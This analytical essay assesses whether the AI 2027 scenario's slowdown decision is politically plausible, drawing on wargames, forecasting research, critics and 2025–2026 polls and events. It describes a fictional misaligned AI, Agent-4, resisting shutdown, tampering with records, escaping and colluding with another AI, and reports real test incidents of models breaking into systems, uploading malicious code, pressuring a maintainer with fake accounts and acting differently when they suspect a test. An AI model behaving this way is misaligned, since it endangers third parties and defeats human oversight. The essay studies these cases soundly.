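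The project's standard game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen a copy, so the players can't regulate AI in 2026 or prevent the theft. The committee in the story votes in October, which players reach after only two or three rounds if each round covers two or three months. Adler played after AI 2027 came out, so the 25 or so earlier games may have worked differently.

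The games influenced the story, but the AI Futures Project does not appear to have published how often players raced or slowed down when they acted as the government or the leading company.

A tally would help but still leave a lot of uncertainty. If players had slowed down in 10 out of 25 similar games, the true rate for such games could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The games were probably not that similar either, because the authors were rewriting the story at the time.

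The organisers would also need to publish the instructions they gave players. In one variant of the game, they asked the people playing the American government to be much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect in reality. The United States led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another variant, China was the worried and competent country, while everyone else behaved roughly as expected. With less computing power and influence to bargain with, China couldn't persuade even an economic partner like Brazil to support its proposal, and the AIs won easily. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and one game of each kind proves very little about diplomacy. But a tally that combined the two games would be almost meaningless, because the instructions to one team largely decided whether a pause was possible.

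### Can role-play predict political decisions?

There is decent evidence that role-play predicts the outcome of a conflict better than expert judgement does. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Kesten Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting what the parties to six conflicts would decide. Some people read about a conflict and used their unaided judgement. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, applied their expertise. Students acted out the dispute as the opposing parties, and Green treated their decisions as forecasts. Random guessing would have been right about 27% of the time.

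| Green's experiments | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six conflicts | 28% correct (207 forecasts) | 37% (99) | 64% (158) |
| Eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research | 32% (357) | 31% (102) | 62% (105) |

Role-players beat the game theorists in five of the first six conflicts. The exception was a case about a drug company's policy, in which the game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, found some biases in the experiment's design but concluded that they favoured the game theorists. He thought role-play's true advantage was probably larger than measured, and that the game theorists' small lead over unaided judgement might not be real.

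The game theorists could still have been unlucky in the choice of conflicts. To check this, Green added three conflicts of the types that game theory experts preferred (*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*). This made little difference, and in the combined results for eight conflicts, the game theorists did no better than students using unaided judgement. Green (2004) also reported these combined results in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*.

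This is probably because it is hard to imagine a whole dispute alone. A forecaster has to work out what one side will do, how the other will respond, and what the first will do next, whereas a role-player only has to respond to what the other player has just done.

AI 2027 therefore had good reason to use games instead of relying on discussion. But its authors also decided what to take from each game, and they built the story by asking what would happen next. That is much closer to unaided judgement, which did barely better than guessing in Green's experiments. The authors know far more about AI than Green's students knew about his conflicts, which should help with the technical parts of the story. Whether this knowledge helps with the politics is less clear, since the game theorists' expertise gave them little or no advantage.

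Green's success rate also doesn't automatically apply to the AI 2027 games. His conflicts were real and had already ended, so he could check each forecast against what the parties had decided. He also had many forecasts for each conflict, so one odd session had little effect on the average. In the AI 2027 games, the organisers invent the situation, the players can try almost anything, and nobody can check the result yet. Even a 62% success rate would leave a long story likely to contain errors. If that rate applied independently to three decisions in a row, role-play would get all three right only 24% of the time.

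### Who plays, and who decides what happens

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run the largest known series of games about advanced AI. Its "Day After" exercises put players in the middle of a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute threat to American security or prosperity and a sign that AI is about to transform the world. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of another scenario. The players formed a version of the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on security, and they recommended what the government should do.

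RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in one year, with more than 1,400 player-hours in two-hour sessions. That is about 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts its total number of runs in the hundreds.

The games have been repeated often enough to show patterns that a single game would miss. In the Two Moonshots exercises, players' recommendations followed their views on whether China or unsafe AI was the greater danger. The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 faces nearly the same choice, so an organiser who fills it with AI safety researchers should expect more votes to slow down than one who invites defence officials, even if both groups read the same briefing. People who accept invitations to an AI 2027 game are probably more worried about misalignment than a typical cabinet, which would make a slowdown more common in the games than in reality.

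RAND's players also have an easier task than Green's. They jointly advise one government on its response, so they do much less of the bargaining between opponents that probably made Green's role-players accurate. RAND says it runs the games to prepare policymakers for a crisis, and a game can do that well without predicting policymakers' choices.

Intelligence Rising is another long-running game, developed by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State. Teams play countries or companies, such as the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues collected lessons from facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. The facilitators repeatedly saw races between the teams make the world less stable. In many games, they also saw international agreements emerge and then come under strain. In both endings of AI 2027, human diplomats fail to reach a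 treaty before the AIs step in. The games suggest that AI 2027 may be too pessimistic about getting an agreement signed, though perhaps not about making it last. But the facilitators were describing themes from memory, so their account does not provide a rate either.

The game's briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, may encourage players to cooperate. In it, the organisers tell players that they were chosen for their background in developing or regulating AI, and that the game should help them "pre-empt problems that may arise". This gives players good reason to look for problems and try to solve them. A real president also has to think about winning an election and keeping the tech industry happy.

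Facilitators also influence the results, because they decide what each move leads to. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. His judgement was reasonable, but he could have ruled instead that the ban merely slowed China down. The American team would then have learned that toughness works, and would probably have played the next round differently.

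The facilitator of an AI 2027 game must similarly decide how much ground would be lost in a pause and how persuasive the AI is. One player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games. If the facilitator lets the AI talk officials into almost anything, a vote to slow down may not last long, and the players may conclude that human decisions hardly matter.

Players who have read AI 2027 also know how the race ending turns out. They might slow down to avoid it, or race to see whether they can get a better outcome.

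## Is the choice to slow down believable where the story puts it?

Max Harms agrees with most of AI 2027, but thinks its only realistic ending is the one in which humanity dies. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views, not the institute's, he writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Other critics can imagine a committee voting to slow down, but doubt that Agent-4 would allow the slowdown, or that so much would depend on one vote so late in the story.

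### A run of lucky events

Harms names five things that have to go right in the slowdown ending:

- Agent-4 stays in OpenBrain's datacenters and makes no plans for a shutdown.
- The American president and China's leader take misalignment seriously. Harms expects people who are used to leading humans to ask for better oversight, not for a fundamentally different kind of mind.
- The two countries coordinate. Harms expects both to cheat by doing research in secret, and thinks that if both did pause, people who wanted to go faster would take the models to other countries.
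- The 2028 election is not very partisan. Harms expects Donald Trump to try for a third term, which would either break the cooperation or lead him to use the AIs to get re-elected.
- The political order survives international tension, fears of oligarchy and claims that owning an AI is slavery.

Only the first two items on Harms's list affect the committee's vote in October 2027. The others are mostly objections to the happy ending, which comes later, so a reader could share all of his doubts about the election and still expect the committee to slow down.

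He expresses his doubts about the vote itself in his comments on the leak. He finds the Oversight Committee and the contract that creates it plausible. But he expects serious people to dismiss the *New York Times* story as exaggerated, OpenBrain's press office to deny it, and other news to crowd it out. When 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, he takes this to mean that the vast majority still aren't taking it seriously. That seems wrong, since someone who worries about AI but worries more about prices wouldn't be in the 20%. He is more convincing when he predicts that the warnings will all be ambiguous and that people in power will learn to ignore them. This is a good description of the race ending, and AI 2027 gives no reason why it should be any less true of the slowdown ending.

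AI 2027 concedes that its slowdown ending needs luck. Harms accepts that the ending isn't presented as realistic, but suspects it is even less realistic than the authors think. The concession is a better defence of the alignment research than of the politics, because Lifland treats the politics as mostly a forecast. Most of Harms's doubts are about the politics.

The AI Futures Project's best evidence on the politics comes from its tabletop exercises. In its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a few months of upheaval end in a grand treaty. Kokotajlo comments that this feels a bit too fast and too optimistic to him, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the exercises. "Quite often" isn't a rate, and the players may be unusually worried about AI, but this is still some evidence that a sudden agreement isn't extremely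 unlikely.

Harms also judges the two endings by different standards. He disagrees with many details of the story that leads to the race ending. He expects no clear leader among the American companies, and thinks China could be level or even ahead by August 2027, with Taiwan perhaps under blockade. He still calls the race ending realistic because he expects the same result by a slightly different route. But he judges the slowdown ending by its particular events. A fair comparison would also count other routes by which humans might stay in control. He mentions one, a global moratorium, and considers it extremely hard to achieve.

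### Why does Agent-4 allow it?

Soon after AI 2027 came out, commenters asked why Agent-4 lets the committee cut off its copies' shared memory. Agent-4 knows how researchers detect misalignment, and if it helps to guard the company's network, it can probably read their messages about catching it. Engineers would also need to plan, write and test the cut-off without alerting the AI that watches their systems. Without openly revolting, Agent-4 could have prepared a way out in advance, let a competitor steal it, or leaked embarrassing stories about the more cautious committee members.

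Kokotajlo replied that he had considered this problem and decided to leave the story as it was. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get its way. The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could respond. Escaping would also be dangerous, because OpenBrain would punish an attempt much more harshly than a lie about research, and an escaped copy would have little computing power and soon fall behind other AIs.

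He added that if Agent-4 could persuade the committee, the result would be the scenario's race ending. On this view, the commenters have shown that the slowdown ending is less likely, not that it is incoherent. This is a good answer, but it makes the fork less useful as a guide to politics. AI 2027 doesn't describe any lobbying by Agent-4 before the vote. If there was some, the 6–4 vote to continue may owe more to Agent-4's persuasion than to anyone's judgement about China, and readers can learn little from it about how real officials would choose.

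The commenters pointed out that doing nothing is risky for Agent-4 too. Kokotajlo accepted that their alternatives were plausible. None had come up in the project's games, which he thought might be because the players lacked imagination. In 2026, commenting on the AI Futures Project's later scenario, he called it a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

Harms expects Agent-4 to be much more active than AI 2027 depicts. He points out that it will have read AI 2027, so it will know that the Oversight Committee might shut it down. He expects it to escape as a precaution and to arrange for something to happen if its owners switch it off. After a misalignment scandal, it could campaign for recognition as a person, and he thinks countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would happily host it. In that case, the committee's vote in Washington would not settle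 what happened to Agent-4.

### A late choice by one committee

*Inference* magazine's review quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, accusing the AI 2027 team of "burying leverage points for action". The story does pass over many points before October 2027 at which somebody could have changed its course.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think individuals, institutions and policymakers would have many chances to intervene. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be large but gradual. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that these chances exist because a long chain of causes lies between a new capability and its effects on society, and because benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. They also think many of the limits on an AI's power are outside the system, so it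 couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

OpenBrain never releases Agent-4 to the public, so the danger grows inside the company, where customers and product regulators have little influence. Whether the choice to slow down is believable therefore depends partly on whether an AI can become that dangerous without being used outside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it can, because they expect the most capable AI to need feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace of progress.

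The two camps agree on more than this suggests. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who helped write AI 2027's fork, join Narayanan and Kapoor in warning that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. All five want independent auditors to evaluate AIs during training as well as at the end, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They also say current AIs shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, including datacenters and tech companies. An auditor with access to Agent-4 in September could have raised the alarm without a leak, and that might have made the fork unnecessary.

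In AI 2027, neither courts nor American states help decide what happens to Agent-4, though Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that courts would object if the committee controlled the 2028 election. By October 2027 there is a decent reason to leave both out. Agent-4 makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week, so it would make about six years of progress during six weeks of hearings, and a ruling could easily come too late. That doesn't explain their absence in early 2026, when AI makes algorithmic progress only 1.5 times as fast and a state could still have required companies to publish their safety tests.

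AI 2027 also relies on one company being well ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. Harms calls this "very wrong", because researchers change jobs, publish results and talk at parties, and companies have to release their models to attract staff and investors. Kokotajlo has since said that the race is closer than he realised, though he still thinks a lead of a couple of months is a reasonable guess for a few years from now. If several companies were level, a vote about OpenBrain alone would settle very little, because another American company could overtake it within weeks if it slowed down. The committee would need power over all of them.

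*LessDoom*, a response published the day after AI 2027, makes a more hopeful case for competition. It names four companies with roughly equal models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) and adds a possible Chinese one. It argues that a misaligned AI would have to hide its plans from all the others or persuade them to help, and that persuading them would require them to be misaligned in the same way. In AI 2027's race ending, however, the Chinese AI works out what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans even though their goals differ. Competing AIs can therefore check each other only if at least one of them would warn people rather than make a deal.

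*LessDoom* also complains that AI 2027 ignores the main risk of an American slowdown, a greater chance that Chinese labs win. This is only partly right, because DeepCent does catch up in the slowdown ending, though OpenBrain soon regains its lead and America never loses the race. A third ending, in which America slows down and China builds superintelligence first, would have given more weight to the concerns of the committee members who favored speed. One reader of *LessDoom* replied that an American slowdown could give China room to slow down as well, and that a misaligned AI would kill everyone whichever country built it. The second point is good if Agent-4 is misaligned, but the committee doesn't know that yet.

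Neither ending explores what would happen if China slowed down first. Its leaders ask for a pause, and in the slowdown ending they consider going to war to get one, but they never try stopping DeepCent and challenging Washington to do the same. Stopping first would be a large gamble for a country with 12% of the world's AI computing power. But a government that expects to lose the race has less to give up by stopping, and Harms thinks China is, for now, fairly comfortable following slightly behind.

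*Inference* magazine's review finds the leaders in AI 2027 implausibly reckless. The reviewer argues that great powers fear anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence, so nobody on the committee would be "jubilant" about a decisive advantage over China. The reviewer also objects that the story gives every other country only a background role, and finds the bad ending less frightening because leaders have to act irresponsibly to reach it. But the reviewer admits it is hard to say what a responsible leader should do, since there are sensible arguments against both pausing and regulation. The committee faces this problem in October, and its members wouldn't have to be reckless to accept the chief executive's compromise, which they could easily see as the responsible choice.

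When Kokotajlo's team wrote a recommendation instead of a forecast, it placed the decision earlier and involved more countries. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios describes the plan as a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries advance slowly and share everything except the trained models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter arrangement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research, and track AI chips to check that members complied. Some people in the industry also want to prepare early. Fortune (2026) reports that staff from rival AI companies asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI development, though they didn't ask any company to slow down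 yet.

Despite these proposals, AI 2027 may have put its fork in the right place, because governments may well waste their early chances, which could leave only a late vote by ten people. But the two endings aren't evidence that this is likely, because both assume it. There is also some reason to be less confident in the forecast's politics than in its technology. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has acknowledged. They decline to write scenarios of their own, and stress that human and political choices could still lead to radically different futures.

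### What changes when Agent-4 fights back

The 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project addresses two of these objections. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, which are only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists its shutdown. The main author wrote the scenario during a research training programme. Lifland and Kokotajlo were heavily involved in choosing the events and broadly agree that the events are at least plausible.

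Competition pushes the companies to release powerful AIs sooner. In mid-2027, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses medication. The AI removes a safety check to speed up the software, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four intensive care patients die. People are already angry about unemployment and suicides linked to AI, and protests follow in several states. Congress then passes a law that requires companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for national security tests. It also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

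A whistleblower still leaks the memo in October, but no committee votes on it. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's best model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has already tampered with its records and tries to cast suspicion on Elara-3, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. The experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In AI 2027, the two sides argue about who should carry the burden of proof. Here the president settles that question by treating a probability of misalignment above 50% as enough for a shutdown.

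By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. In November it spreads across the internet and offers to help dozens of governments resist American domination. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that uses it and offers computing power to those that accept American oversight, but more than a dozen refuse. In December, Iran attacks an Elaris datacenter with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The misaligned AIs then offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 agrees and informs the White House.

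| | AI 2027, slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation before the leak | The president ignores rivals' requests for it | Congress passes a law after the hospital deaths |
| Who decides about Agent-4 | The Oversight Committee, by 6–4 | The president, after AIs test each other |
| What Agent-4 does | Accepts its shutdown | Escapes and recruits governments |
| Which company ends up in charge | OpenBrain | Elaris Labs |
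| When the AIs make peace | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| How they enforce it | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |

The main author was surprised to end up so close to AI 2027's slowdown ending. Two other versions, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, ran into problems. The author took the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and wonders whether the similarity reflects something about the world or just a lack of imagination.

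This is not strong evidence that the original outcome is robust, because the scenario also helps humanity by making alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Elaris succeeds at alignment partly because the main author is more optimistic about it than the rest of the team. The author also thought it plausible that the final deal would collapse into a world war, and chose the equally plausible ending in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

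The political decision matters much less if Agent-4 resists. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, catching and shutting down Agent-4 removes the immediate danger. In the 2026 scenario, where Agent-4 resists, the president makes the cautious choice, and the world still comes close to war two months later. The vote in AI 2027 could decide whether humanity survived only because Agent-4 did nothing to protect itself.

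The extra companies make shutting down Agent-4 a more believable decision. Elara-3 helps produce the evidence against Agent-4 and gives the president another advanced AI to use, so the president gives up less by shutting Agent-4 down than in AI 2027. But a closer race would also push companies to neglect safety to keep up, an obvious harm that the scenario says little about. The main author gave this harm little weight because OpenBrain already uses only 3% of its computing power for alignment in AI 2027.

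One reader thought the scenario gave both the public and the government too much credit. The reader argued that four hospital deaths would be in the news for a day, and that it might take about 10,000 to change policy. This reader underrates the months of anger that come before the deaths in the story, and Congress had already been debating the bill. But the scenario does assume a competent government, and much of the outcome depends on that assumption. The scenario also makes alignment easier, whereas a cleaner test would have changed only the number of companies and Agent-4's behaviour. If alignment had been harder, Elara-3 might also have been misaligned, and then nobody at the December negotiations would have been on humanity's side.

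## How do the story's political events compare with 2025 and 2026?

As of early December 2026, the committee's vote is still ten months away in the story's timeline, so nobody can check it yet. The events leading up to it are easier to compare. Polls already show that the public is wary of AI, as in the story, but hardly any Americans call it the country's most important problem. AI models have broken into real companies' systems without setting off anything like the story's October crisis. The United States and China also agreed to talk about AI almost a year before the story's diplomats start outlining a treaty.

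### What the published gradings cover

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the first nine months of the story with real events. It found that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July after a preliminary look at newer data. The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions, none of them political. Seven are about computing power, and the others it discusses are about test scores, revenue, company valuations and how much AI helps with research.

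This is mostly because the 2025 chapters contain so little politics. The closest they come is OpenBrain assuring the government that its model will refuse malicious requests, and the grading covers only the hacking and bioweapons abilities mentioned alongside that assurance. The 65% figure therefore doesn't measure how well AI 2027 predicts what governments do.

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent project, has tried to cover more of the story. It rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as too early to test. Its author, who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, thinks the predictions about safety, security and governance are doing better than those about raw capability. His two examples are Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year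 before Agent-2 becomes that good at hacking in the story, and the relationship between the Defense Department and AI companies. Only the second is political, and he does not say how many of the 53 predictions are.

Forecasters who shared some of the AI 2027 team's outlook also misjudged public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey designed partly to track whether the world was moving towards automated AI research. Respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated how prominent AI would become with the public.

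The most recent estimate moves the technology closer to the story's schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows down; in the story it arrives in August 2027. If they are right, the technical conditions for the October crisis could arrive roughly on time, even if the political conditions are not in place.

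### Claims dated to the end of 2026

The story makes only a few political claims about 2026, and most of them are vague.

| Date in the story | Claim | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research and pool it under one company | Doubtful |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Unconfirmed, and open until the end of the month |
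| Late 2026 | The Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with the leading AI company | Right about the contracts, wrong about "quietly" |
| Late 2026 | Many people fear that AI will take their jobs | Roughly right |

The claim about China matters most for the fork, because the case for racing depends on a strong DeepCent. In the story, a single group of companies soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* put the chance that China would nationalise AI research at 9%, but this is weak evidence because the market is small and uses play money. The story's nationalisation also takes a year to complete, so a strict judge could mark the prediction wrong in December 2026 even if nationalisation had already begun.

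The protest matters much less. Ten thousand people would be a modest march for Washington, and one march of that size would be weak evidence of what Congress might do.

*AI 2027* seems to have missed a bigger source of opposition, which is local resistance to datacenters. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI datacenter near them, 48% of them strongly as a share of all Americans. According to State of AI Report's *Predictions*, this opposition became an issue in the 2026 election campaign, but the forecast earned only partial credit because it had also said the opposition would affect the results. In the story, OpenBrain builds the largest datacenters in the world without local opposition. One county couldn't stop Agent-4 by refusing a building permit, but enough refusals could slow the growth in computing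 power that produces it.

In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, more than a year before it expands its AI contracting in the story. It also divided the work among all four, whereas in the story it relies on OpenBrain. Its relationship with one of the four companies later broke down publicly.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. This fits the story's claim that "many people" are afraid, but the claim is so vague that almost any result would have fitted it.

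### Public opinion and the 2027 figures

No real poll is exactly comparable to OpenBrain's net approval of minus 35% in July 2027, because that figure is for a company and most pollsters ask about AI in general. Poll results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in each. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% are more concerned than excited, 9% are more excited, and 37% choose the middle answer. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports a less extreme result from an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) finds slightly more people favourable than unfavourable, so Roser's title is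 a little too strong.

| Poll | Positive | Negative | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story, July 2027 (OpenBrain) | 25% | 60% | −35 |
| Pew, reported by Roser | 9% | 52% | −43 |
| ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos, reported by Political Wire | 42% | 57% | −15 |
| Navigator Research, September 2026 | 42% | 51% | −9 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 46% | 45% | +1 |

The story's figure falls inside this range, but the range is wide enough that many other guesses would have too. The direction of change is also unclear. Navigator Research found a ten-point improvement in a month, part of which may be noise, while YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests a change in the opposite direction in September.

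YouGov's results support one of the story's more specific guesses, that legislators in the opposition party would be the keenest to stop AI. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, whose party holds the White House. But Navigator Research found that although a majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, Democrats had only a small advantage in trust on the issue, and many people trusted neither party or weren't sure.

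The story's other polling claim, that 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem after the leak, looks much further from real polling. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lets people answer in their own words, and in September 2026 only 1% gave an answer about the advancement of computers or technology. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may have recorded some answers about AI elsewhere. But even if every answer about unemployment (1%) and every "other non-economic" answer (5%) was about AI, the total would be about 7%.

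In the slowdown ending, 20% is enough to put AI at the top of the list, but the same share would put it second on the September 2026 list, behind the government or poor leadership, which 30% named.

Other polls from the autumn also showed that AI was a minor concern. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten midterm voters chose the economy as the top issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. In Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran rank highest. An AP-NORC survey that asked directly about AI found it well behind the economy and living costs, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

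In 2026, Americans seemed to dislike AI without basing their votes on it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports another AP-NORC poll, in which 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast. A president who ignored them would probably lose few votes over it, at least while groceries and petrol cost so much.

AI could go from 1% to 20% in a few weeks, since Gallup's records show that priorities have shifted this quickly before. In early September 2001, 39% of Americans named an economic problem. By mid-October, after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, only 20% did. But that shift followed attacks that killed thousands of people, while the one in the story follows a newspaper article. Still, the public in the story has watched AI take over a good deal of remote work, so it might react to bad news about AI much more strongly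 than the public of 2026 would.

### The nearest counterparts to the leak

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested how people react to bad news about AI. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

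Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. Google confirmed the same about Gemini in September.

In a separate case in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reports that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement is genuine.

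These incidents are almost the reverse of the story's memo, which makes people suspect a plot without proving any wrongdoing. In 2026 everybody knew what the models had done, and the companies could describe the cause as recklessness and bad test design. Anthropic also published its own incidents. Part of the anger in the story comes from secrecy, and people have less reason for that kind of anger when a company discloses its failures.

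Anthropic finished assessing the first four incidents by September. It published another assessment, of the British test, in October, about three months after the test and the same month as the institute's investigation. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on AI risks for senators of both parties on 16 September, seven weeks after the first disclosure. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, all of whom have warned about advanced AI, with an hour to speak. Two weeks later, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. In the story, the leak, the subpoenas and the creation of the Oversight Committee all happen in October.

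The incidents may not have prompted either event, because some legislators were already worried. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April where the discussion turned to existential risk, but the members had very different fears. One Democrat was concerned about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. A Republican asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses. Another Republican feared an AI might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had concluded the action was immoral. A legislator with that last fear wants AIs to be more obedient, and might not join a coalition to slow AI development.

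The public reaction was small. Gallup's figure for technology was 1% in both August and September, and Navigator Research's early October poll showed AI becoming more popular. This suggests that disclosures of misbehaviour don't cause a backlash on their own when nobody has been hurt. It is only weak evidence about how the public would react to a leak in 2027, when AI would be far more capable and more people would have lost work to it.

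The year's largest clash between Washington and an AI company was over military use of Anthropic's models, and was unrelated to these incidents. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which the White House in the story keeps in reserve. Within days of Anthropic's final refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government.

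AI 2027 was right that a defence contract could give the White House power over an AI company. But in the story officials use the contract to add oversight, whereas in February real officials used it to demand fewer restrictions. A court intervened in the dispute after about a month, which is quick for a court but probably too slow for an AI like Agent-4.

### Steps towards restraint

In reality, the United States and China began talking about AI well before August 2027, when the story's diplomats first consider a treaty. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful in a crisis like the story's, because each government could use it to tell the other about a suspect AI before the press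 reports it.

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

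None of this limits how fast either country can develop AI, and "human control" is easy to endorse because every government thinks it already has that control. The story's claim that there will be no treaty before the fork may well be correct. But if the two governments already have people who meet to discuss an agreement, the less worried members of a real committee will find it harder to dismiss one as extreme and unlikely.

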